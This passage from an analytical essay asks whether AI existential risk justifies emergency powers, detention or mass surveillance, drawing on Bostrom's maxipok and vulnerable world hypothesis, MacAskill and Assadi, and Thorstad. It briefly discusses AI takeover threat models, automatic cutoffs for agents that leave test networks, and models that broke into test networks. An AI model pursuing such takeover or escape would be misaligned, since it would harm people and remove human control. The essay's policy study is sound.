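This may not mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of human research took effect at once. In that case the steep fall would be a single catch-up and not continue. Two broader indexes of capability also show no corresponding change. To explain this mismatch, METR suggested in a note of 5 December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is only a hypothesis.

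METR's study of Anthropic found a smaller but more direct acceleration. METR estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The estimates are very uncertain, and METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the public version had several plausible interpretations.

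By contrast, Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November. Both statements can be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need a lot of help from AI just to keep up its old pace.

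| Company | Measure | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pretraining loss, since February 2026 | About 7 times as fast |
| Anthropic | Overall capabilities, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3) |
| Google DeepMind | Internal capability index, as of October 2026 | No significant change |

People still guide much of the work that AI agents do. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, but in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, a person had to intervene at least once.

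Even the middle estimate is a problem for legislators. If progress has doubled in speed, a law that takes three years to pass must deal with changes that would once have taken six. The AI Security Institute found that in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended test network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. Seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened one on every attempt. This pace is a reason for flexible laws and quicker regulators, but it does not show that courts have no time to hear a case.

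### A catastrophe that takes years

The argument from speed usually assumes a sudden, or decisive, catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh explains how a catastrophe could instead be accumulative. Smaller harms from AI build up and interact, institutions gradually lose their ability to recover from shocks, and eventually a moderate shock causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar, since each emission seems minor but together they can do lasting damage.

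Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Any one of these problems might be manageable alone, but together they make one another worse. For example, governments respond to unrest with more surveillance, citizens resist it, and governments then increase surveillance further.

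*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower loss of control that requires neither a hostile AI nor a sudden leap in ability. Leaders now have a reason to look after people because economies and states depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, that reason weakens, and institutions may become less responsive to what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for instance, has less to fear from its voters. Even if each replacement makes sense for whoever makes it, people could end up with no influence over their future.

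*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both scenarios for assuming that technology advances without interruption while people gradually lose power. Companies paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, which suggests that people can still react to bad news. But gradual harm is easy to overlook, and a company that loses money by pausing has a reason not to look for it.

If the danger accumulates over years, the argument from speed is much weaker. For most of that time the danger would not meet Walzer's condition of imminence, and legislatures could hold hearings, pass laws and amend them. The final collapse might be quick, but preventing it would depend on the work of the preceding years. The argument from permanence may still hold, because people who had lost their economic and political influence might have no peaceful way to get it back, and no single event would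 mark their last chance. This supports early and persistent regulation. Emergency powers could make matters worse by concentrating authority in governments that were already becoming less dependent on their citizens.

### Which measures can speed justify?

Automatic limits are the natural defence against very fast actions. A company can set its systems to cut off an agent that leaves its test network, or to cap the computing power it may use before a person approves more. The case for measures that people can undo is especially strong here, since a machine that launched missiles on warning might have started a nuclear war during a false alarm in 1979. Even pausing an agent that runs hospital equipment can be dangerous, so its operators need a safe way to carry on without it.

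An AI takeover that took days would call for an emergency plan. Companies and governments can decide in advance who may order a data centre disconnected, on what evidence, when the order expires, and who reviews it. These are fixed procedures of the kind Scarry describes, and legislators can debate them publicly before any emergency.

Prior authorization suits rapid growth because it requires developers to meet a safety standard before they build or release a more capable system. Pachocki has proposed a voluntary version, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each one until their ability to monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Such limits work at any pace of progress because they are tied to what a system can do rather than to a date.

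One weakness of a speed limit on AI is the choice of what to measure. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from later training, which a limit on loss would not restrict. Laboratories can also shift their effort to other models. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, its computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, but work on other models used about 85 percent of the computing power this freed. A rule that covers only one kind of training or one model may therefore slow progress less than it seems to.

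The speed of AI does much less to justify measures against people. Someone planning an attack with AI might need only minutes to carry it out, so the police may have to act before a judge can hear the case. Ordinary law already allows for this. American police can arrest a suspect without a warrant if they have probable cause, and a judge must normally review the arrest within 48 hours. The review comes just after the arrest instead of before it, but the police still need evidence of a crime. Once the suspect is in custody and the computers are disconnected, the urgency is over. It cannot justify holding someone for years without trial, as the United States did at Guantánamo Bay.

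## Does maxipok justify exceptional measures?

The size of the stakes gives officials a more lasting reason to act than urgency, which soon passes. If an existential catastrophe would prevent trillions of future lives, even a tiny reduction in its probability might seem to outweigh any wrong done to people alive now. This argument usually starts from maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

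### How Bostrom derives the rule

Bostrom stated the rule in 2002, in the same paper that defended pre-emptive force. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gave the main argument a year later. It argues that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than about how soon humanity settles space, even though stars are meanwhile burning energy that could support people. If settled galaxies can support life for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose one percent of the total, and so would one extra percentage point of existential risk. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants the largest expected total of happiness should make reducing that risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

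In his 2013 case for maxipok, Bostrom assumes that a life usually has positive value and that two similar lives have twice the value of one. He also assumes that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. Roberts rejects this last assumption. If all of them are granted, the remaining step is to estimate how much life a catastrophe would prevent.

| What the future might contain | Bostrom's estimate |
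|---|---|
| A billion people at a time, on Earth only, for a billion years | 10<sup>16</sup> lives |
| Biological humans throughout the reachable universe | 10<sup>34</sup> years of life |
| Minds running on computers | 10<sup>54</sup> years of life, or 10<sup>52</sup> lives |

The last figure assumes that one star can power 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup>, so each star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds at once. Bostrom's most cautious calculation uses only the first row, 10<sup>16</sup> lives. On that figure, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>) is worth 100 million lives. He concludes that reducing existential risk should be a dominant aim whenever people act out of "impersonal concern for humankind as a whole".

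People can care about humanity's survival without accepting these calculations. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. That loyalty is a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe, but it gives us no number to multiply, and tiny reductions in risk look so valuable only because of the multiplication.

### The limits Bostrom sets

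Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb and "not a principle of absolute validity", because there are other moral ends besides preventing catastrophe. He offers it as a way to set priorities, so that people don't waste their limited money and time on "feel-good projects" that achieve little. A donor can follow maxipok by funding asteroid research instead of a local museum, and this wrongs no one.

Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is best. Some risk of extinction remains however careful people are. For example, a change in the vacuum of space that began in a remote galaxy might destroy the Earth without warning. The worst outcome of every action is therefore extinction, so someone following maximin would do whatever is most enjoyable if the end is near (Bostrom's joking example is partying). Maxipok avoids this result because it depends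 on how probable a catastrophe is, not on whether one is possible. Cheney was closer to maximin in this respect, because he wanted to treat a one percent chance as a certainty.

But maxipok doesn't distinguish between OK outcomes. Both a free and flourishing world and a drab and unjust one count as OK, as long as the loss isn't drastic.

### Using maxipok to override rights

Suppose a government believes that detaining 1,000 AI researchers without trial would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe by one in a million. With 10<sup>16</sup> lives at stake, the expected gain is ten billion lives. If the reduction were one in a trillion, the expected gain would still be 10,000 lives, ten times the number of detainees. The detention would be justified under Judge Hand's formula for the same reason.

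Maxipok only concerns which outcomes are best, but this argument uses it to draw a conclusion about what a government may do to people. Bostrom's 2002 case for attacking a country that refuses controls did concern what governments may do, but it assumed that catastrophe was highly probable and that persuasion had failed. He did not defend using force to achieve a one-in-a-million effect. He also said the attack should be no greater than necessary and suggested that it may be right to compensate the people of the country attacked, many of whom bear little responsibility for their leaders' choices.

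It is also hard to know whether the arrests would raise or lower the risk when their effect is so small. They might slow a dangerous project, or they might drive it into secrecy and teach other researchers never to report a hazard. If the detention raised existential risk by one in a million on balance, the same arithmetic would put the expected loss at ten billion lives. Bostrom himself warned in 2013 that officials could exploit speculative risks to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies and restrictions on civil liberties, and that the result "could easily be a net increase in existential risk". In a note, he suggested guarding against this by worrying less about smaller dangers, such as a terrorist attack that kills a few thousand, as worry about existential risk grows, so that the total amount of fear stays roughly constant.

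Maxipok can even forbid an exceptional measure, because Bostrom counts a permanent, repressive world regime as an existential catastrophe. He thinks constant surveillance and chemical manipulation of the brain might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. Suppose emergency powers would cut the risk of extinction from 3 to 1 percent but carry a 4 percent chance of leading to permanent tyranny. The probability of an OK outcome would fall from 97 to about 95 percent, so anyone who follows maxipok should reject the powers.

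This protection applies only to regimes that would destroy most of the future's value, so under maxipok a regime that made the world slightly worse forever would be acceptable.

### The Strong World Government case

Forethought's paper *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, bases an objection on this gap. In their example, small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons able to kill everyone. The world's governments could unite in a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and cause a lock-in, an event after which a distribution of power, a set of values or an institution becomes effectively permanent. Citizens would live under more authoritarian control, and civilization would be 5 percent less valuable at every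 future time.

Suppose a future without the world government is worth 100 if nobody causes human extinction, and extinction is worth 0. If the chance of extinction is 1 percent, the expected value without the government is 0.99 × 100 = 99. Forming the government removes that risk but leads to a future worth 95, so it lowers the expected value by 4. Someone following maxipok would still form it, because it raises the probability of an OK outcome from 99 to 100 percent.

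MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects with a general formula. Let *x* be an action, and let *b* be a baseline in which the decision-maker does nothing useful. *P<sub>x</sub>* and *P<sub>b</sub>* are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe in each case. *K<sub>x</sub>* and *K<sub>b</sub>* are the expected values of the future in each case, provided that no catastrophe happens. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the action's overall impact is *P<sub>x</sub>K<sub>x</sub>* − *P<sub>b</sub>K<sub>b</sub>*, which is the same as

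(*P<sub>x</sub>* − *P<sub>b</sub>*)*K<sub>b</sub>* + *P<sub>x</sub>*(*K<sub>x</sub>* − *K<sub>b</sub>*).

The part before the plus sign is the existential impact, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. Maxipok counts only this part. The rest is the trajectory impact, the gain or loss from changing how good a surviving world will be. For the world government, the sum is (1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

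| Extinction risk that the government removes | Value without it | Value with it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 95 | −4 |
| 3% | 97 | 95 | −2 |
| 5% | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| 10% | 90 | 95 | +5 |

The government is worth forming only if it lowers the risk by more than 5 percentage points, but someone following maxipok would form it in every row of the table.

The result depends on the loss being permanent. If the world government dissolved after a century and civilization recovered fully, a 5 percent loss in one century out of ten million would be negligible beside a 1 percent risk of extinction. So the objection is strong mainly against measures that may never end. Officials can't always tell whether the measures they create will end. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who secures power for only ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and during those twenty acquires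 an AI system that can keep the regime in place indefinitely.

### Are there only two kinds of future?

Defenders of maxipok could reply that a permanent 5 percent loss is unrealistic. *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of MacAskill and Assadi's argument, calls the assumption behind this reply Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, almost all possible futures fall into two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, and nothing we do can produce a future outside them. If that is true, and if differences within a cluster are small, the only important thing people can change is the probability of ending up in the good cluster. Bostrom himself had said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad.

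One argument for Dichotomy is that a society that survives and is decent enough might keep correcting its mistakes until it was close to the best possible. In this argument, a good civilization is like an object near a planet, which either escapes or falls all the way in. A related argument is that people who become extremely rich run out of selfish uses for their money and spend the rest on doing good. MacAskill and Assadi answer that a dictator who never died might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. Rich people might also spend their fortunes on a mistaken ideal, such as endless temples to a favoured god.

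Another argument is that there is a limit to how good a future can be. If a hundred billion people were living happy, free and peaceful lives on an unspoiled Earth, hardly anyone would accept a 99.9 percent chance of extinction for a 0.1 percent chance of something better still. This suggests that such a world is already near the limit, in which case most futures where humanity survives might come close to it. But there doesn't seem to be a similar limit to how bad a future can be, since a world of torture ten times as large seems many times worse. Futures where humanity survives could then range from excellent to dreadful, and preventing a dreadful one could matter more than preventing extinction.

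The best use of resources might also be thousands of times better than any ordinary one, which would make every future without it nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. They cite reports of extreme experiences as evidence for it, such as Bertrand Russell's statement that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. But the perceived intensity of light and sound grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave in the same way.

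Their more general objection is that different groups may divide the future between them. If one group uses its share superbly and the others waste theirs, the total value could fall anywhere between the two clusters. They add that nobody knows which of these theories is right, and averaging a two-cluster forecast with a spread-out one leaves plenty of probability in the middle.

The argument about division is less decisive than it looks. With thousands of independent groups, good and bad uses might average out to about the same total whatever anyone did now, and surviving long enough to reach that stage would again matter most. A single counterexample also can't refute a rule of thumb, which should be judged by whether people do better following it than they would following some other rule. "Avoid catastrophe" is also easier for rival governments to agree on than a shared picture of a good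 future.

Another defence of maxipok is that the effects of everything except a catastrophe eventually fade, as those of past empires and ideologies have. Forethought's paper gives two reasons to doubt this. An AI system ordered to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups and check each copy against the original, so its goals need not drift as those of human officials do. If distant star systems are easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first may keep them. MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

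Anyone assessing an exceptional measure can ask whether it might cause a permanent loss that is real but not drastic, without settling whether Dichotomy is true in general. MacAskill and Assadi's proposed safeguards include clauses under which major international laws and treaties lapse unless governments renew them, and the same device would suit emergency powers. But their arithmetic safeguards only the future, not individual people. If the risk were 10 percent, it would favour the authoritarian world government.

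### Thorstad's challenge to the numbers

Both maxipok and the calculation above assume that the future is enormously valuable if humanity avoids catastrophe now. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that this assumption overlooks later risks. To live through a billion years, humanity must survive ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − *r*)<sup>10,000,000</sup>. For that chance to reach even one in 100 million, *r* has to fall below about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent.

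Thorstad then recalculates Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. If the risk stays at 20 percent a century, the expected number is only about four billion. At 1 percent it is about 100 billion, and at 0.1 percent about a trillion. Population forecasts lower the numbers further. In one projection that Thorstad cites, the average woman has 1.66 children, and no more than 20 to 30 billion people are born after today, even with no existential risk.

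This produces a surprising result, which Thorstad develops in *High risk, low reward*. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life, and suppose the risk is the same in every century. Anyone who survives this century can expect a total of *v* / *r*. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so it is worth

*fr* × *v* / *r* = *fv*.

The *r* cancels out, so removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century, however dangerous the world is. In the example of the detained researchers, with a billion lives a century and a 20 percent risk, the expected gain falls from ten billion lives to about 5,000.

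The estimated value of reducing risk is huge again if the danger is temporary. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18 percent, for dangerous periods of different lengths.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
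|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Someone who faces a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend should spend heavily on surviving it. If the same daily danger will last all year, that person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Hopes that humanity will grow wiser are vague, and settling other planets would protect against asteroids but less clearly against engineered diseases or hostile AI. Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilization under a single power able to manage every risk. This is the most relevant case for AI, and it is troubling because the event that would make the future long enough to justify such large numbers could also be the kind of lock-in that MacAskill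 and Assadi fear.

Critics reply that Thorstad needs more certainty than anyone has. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving a billion years. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that the stakes stay huge unless there is almost no chance of reducing the risk to near zero. A 1 percent chance of a safe future with 10<sup>16</sup> lives still gives an expected 10<sup>14</sup> lives.

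The reply's arithmetic is sound, so Thorstad has not shown that the future is unimportant. But nearly all of the expected value now comes from one optimistic scenario, whose probability nobody can measure. These assumptions raise the estimated value of detaining the researchers from 5,000 lives to 100 million, and a government that wanted to detain them could choose whichever figure suited it.

### Can tiny probabilities justify anything?

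The same method works with probabilities far smaller than the critics' 1 percent. Suppose a stranger tells a minister that jailing a certain man will save 10<sup>52</sup> lives. If the minister gives the story a probability of 10<sup>−40</sup>, the expected gain is still a trillion lives. Another stranger could say the same about releasing him. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if a large enough gain can outweigh any certain harm, however unlikely the gain is. Under such a rule, whoever told the most extravagant story could direct the government's policy.

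People who worry about AI reply that their case is different, since many experts put the risk at several percent. That is a good reply to someone who wants to ignore AI risk altogether, but it gives less support to a particular exceptional measure, which has to be judged by how much it would change the risk. For example, the chance of an AI catastrophe might be 10 percent, while detaining one researcher might change it by one in a billion.

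A government could decide to ignore all probabilities below some threshold. But if it ignores effects of one in a billion, it will dismiss each of 1,000 such detentions when it considers them separately, and may approve them as a single programme with an effect of one in a million. Capping value, as one of the arguments for Dichotomy does, would stop the numbers from growing without end. Oddly, though, what we ought to do today could then depend on how happy ancient or alien civilizations were, since their happiness would already have counted towards the cap.

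Any way of handling tiny chances of enormous prizes may have unwelcome implications. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider a series of gambles, each slightly less likely to win than the one before but with a much bigger prize. Each exchange looks reasonable, but after 1,000 exchanges that each reduce the chance by 1 percent of its current size, a certain prize has become a chance of about 1 in 23,000. Anyone who refuses the last gamble must either reject one of the reasonable-looking exchanges or deny that "better than" carries over from each step to the next. Bostrom also acknowledged in 2013 that very small chances raise important unresolved problems. An argument that relies on such chances is therefore a weak basis for imprisoning someone.

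### Do rights limit the pursuit of good outcomes?

Even with reliable numbers, a government might have no right to act on them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal is. On this view, a donor may follow maxipok when choosing a charity because nobody has a right to the donation, but an official who jails an innocent researcher for the same reason violates the researcher's rights.

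A defender of the detention could answer that an AI catastrophe would violate the rights of eight billion people, so anyone who cares about rights should want to prevent it. On Nozick's view, this doesn't justify the detention, because rights limit what we may do even when violating one would prevent more violations. A surgeon may not kill one patient for organs, even to stop a murderer from killing five. Future people do not clearly change this. If Roberts is right, people who never exist suffer no loss that counts, so their 10<sup>16</sup> possible lives create no claim to weigh against the researcher's freedom.

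The strongest reply is that an absolute constraint becomes very hard to believe when everyone would otherwise die. Many philosophers therefore think that rights can be overridden when the stakes are high enough, a view called threshold deontology. Even then, the government would have to show that jailing this particular person is likely to prevent the catastrophe, and the number of present and future lives at stake is not evidence of that.

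## Does the vulnerable world hypothesis justify watching everyone in advance?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what a civilization would have to do if some future invention made mass destruction easy. Part of his answer is constant surveillance of the whole population. A government needs some reason to think a particular researcher is dangerous to justify jailing them. If it watched everyone, it would not need to know beforehand whom to suspect, because it could wait for somebody to start preparing an attack.

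### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot "un-invent" things.

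Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard might ask other physicists to keep quiet, but to persuade them he would have to explain the danger, which would spread the knowledge. A government might close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would try to guess why.

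In Bostrom's optimistic version, after explosions had destroyed a few cities, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing these materials. In his pessimistic version, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this example. It holds that if people keep developing new technology, they will sooner or later gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The only escape is for civilization to move far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition, which is roughly the present state of the world, by three features:

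- limited capacity for preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop a destructive act before they carry it out. No state can reliably prevent a small group from doing something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes;
- limited capacity for global governance. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake;
- diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

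Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### The types of vulnerability

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, where a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want to cause devastation probably will. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if each attack does more damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that kills billions with a year's work, Bostrom expects civilization would probably fall within a few years.

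In his other types, the people who cause the devastation have ordinary motives.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the devastation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few people who want destruction and can cheaply cause it |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states that gain by attacking first |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people, each doing slight damage for ordinary reasons |
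| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning people who overlook a hidden danger |

For Type-2a, Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which navies could easily track missile submarines. Neither superpower could have counted on its ability to retaliate, so each would have had a strong reason to strike first. For Type-2b, he supposes that the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that ordinary driving and farming led to 15 or 20 degrees of warming. In the Type-0 example, a physics experiment unexpectedly sets off a reaction that turns the whole planet into strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter.

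### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers several gentler remedies and finds that each covers only some cases. Stopping all technological development would cause permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. Slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones makes more sense, but that mostly delays the danger, and it fails if destruction remains easier than defence.

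Another option is to reduce the number of people who want mass destruction, but Bostrom estimates that halving their number might lower the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. He thinks a new technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people may be about as likely to let them kill a billion, or everyone, as to limit them to killing a million. In the worst of these cases, one remaining attacker is enough to cause the catastrophe.

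More specific measures have gaps too. Censorship fails when someone else makes the same discovery, and deterrence fails against people who don't mind being caught. Controls on materials work for uranium, but they would not work if a weapon could be made from something as common as glass.

That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Policing alone could deal with some Type-1 vulnerabilities, and governance alone with some conflicts between states. A germ that could kill billions after a single release would require both, because one country that failed to watch its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refuses surveillance because its constitution protects privacy. He concludes that the two remedies together would stabilize most vulnerabilities.

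### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with an imagined system he calls the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison where one guard could see every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" looks at the pictures and may ask the wearer to explain, or send the police or a drone. An arrest follows only if the wearer ignores repeated warnings. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways a government might use such a system.

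He suggests that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. For eight billion people, the total is

8,000,000,000 × $140 = $1.12 trillion,

which is under 1 percent only if world GDP is above $112 trillion. At market exchange rates it was about $88 trillion when the paper appeared, so the true share would have been slightly more than 1 percent. World GDP has since passed $112 trillion. The claim is therefore about right, but nobody has shown that $140 would pay for the system.

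Wages would be the main difficulty. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had roughly 90,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180. If each officer cost $14,000 a year, wages at that ratio would use up more than half of the $140. The Panopticon is affordable only if software does nearly all the watching. Bostrom thinks it might even save money overall, since it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

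### How many innocent people would be caught?

Bostrom also considers what extreme measures states might try without a universal monitoring system. One is "preemptive incarceration" of anyone with a greater than 1 percent probability, according to some unreliable indicators, of attempting to destroy a city. He predicts that after attacks had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support "incarcerating a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter". He is forecasting how frightened societies might behave and does not recommend either policy. His notes mention milder versions, such as keeping suspects away from the necessary equipment or making only them wear the tags.

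The two figures are consistent with each other. If every prisoner has a 1 percent chance of being a plotter, there are 99 innocent prisoners for each guilty one. (Vice President Cheney's one percent doctrine went further still.)

It is much harder to find evidence good enough to reach even 1 percent. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At exactly one in a million, a world of eight billion people contains 8,000 plotters. Suppose a screening system identifies all of them and also wrongly flags a fraction *e* of everyone else. The number of innocent people flagged for each plotter is then about

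*e* × 8,000,000,000 / 8,000 = *e* × 1,000,000.

| Error rate (*e*) | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 10 | 9% |

An error rate of 0.1 percent would be excellent for most tests of human behaviour. Here it would mean imprisoning eight million innocent people, when the world's prisons now hold about eleven million inmates. To keep to a hundred innocent people per plotter, the system could be wrong about no more than one innocent person in 10,000. That accuracy would be hard to confirm, because there have been too few real plotters of this kind to test the system on.

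The table also assumes that the system judges each person once, but tags would record people every day. If the system judged everyone independently each day, with an error rate of 0.01 percent, it would wrongly flag about 3.6 percent of people within a year, or nearly 290 million. To flag only 800,000 in a year, it could make no more than about one mistake per 3.65 million daily judgments. In practice the mistakes would not be independent. The software would probably flag some people repeatedly, such as chemists and farmers who handle explosive fertilizer. Fewer people would be affected overall, but life would be much worse for those flagged repeatedly.

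The opposite problem is missed plotters. A system that caught 99.9 percent of the 8,000 would miss eight. Civilization would survive if each of those eight destroyed a city, but not if any one of them could kill everyone. To have a 90 percent chance of catching all 8,000, the system could have only about a one in 76,000 chance of missing each one. The usual way to miss fewer plotters is to lower the threshold for suspicion, which flags more innocent people. The system would therefore have to perform best against inventions that could kill everyone, which are also the strongest reason to have it.

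Defenders of the Panopticon can reply that a false alarm need not lead to prison. If the software wrongly flagged eight million people and an officer only asked each of them what they were doing, the harm to each would be small. This questioning would also cut the error rate from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent if officers wrongly confirmed one false alarm in ten. The tags are also meant to catch people who have taken some outward step to prepare an attack, whereas imprisonment on a 1 percent suspicion requires no such step. False positives are therefore a very strong objection to preemptive incarceration but a weaker one to surveillance, where the main worry is what else the watchers might do with their power.

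### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to start watching people after a black ball appears, because a reliable worldwide system would take many years to build and the warning might be very short. In his example, a leading laboratory publishes a paper, and a week later a blogger posts a way to use the result for mass destruction. States might then have only hours or days to respond. International agreement takes even longer, and he points out that decades of effort brought only limited nuclear disarmament, even though both superpowers accepted that the danger was real.

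Bostrom suggests that states could develop the capacity for intrusive surveillance in advance and leave most of it unused. He acknowledges that this would create a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", which is dangerous even if its builders never intend to use it that way. Technical safeguards might reduce the danger, for example by requiring several independent bodies to give permission before anyone saw a recording, and then showing only the relevant part. Bostrom adds that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more reckless one begun in a panic. He thinks the protection might be worth that risk even if the project made totalitarianism somewhat more likely.

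The argument for watching everyone in advance reverses the usual security justification, in which officials say there is no time left for normal procedure. The worry here is that there will be no time later, so a parliament could debate the system openly and at length now. But the argument also supports an exceptional measure when there is no emergency or known threat, and it gives no date at which the measure should end. A state that had watched everyone for fifty years, without anyone inventing a technology that destroys civilization by default, would still have its original reason to continue.

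Bostrom's conclusion is more modest than his examples suggest. He says the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says "almost nothing about the potential downsides", because he thinks people already know them well, and he doesn't judge the overall balance. Some critics, including Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, have still read the paper as a case for mass surveillance.

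He proposes much narrower measures for the near future, none of which requires watching the general public. Governments could track key laboratory equipment, check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous germs, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people own the machines that make it.

### How well does the argument fit AI?

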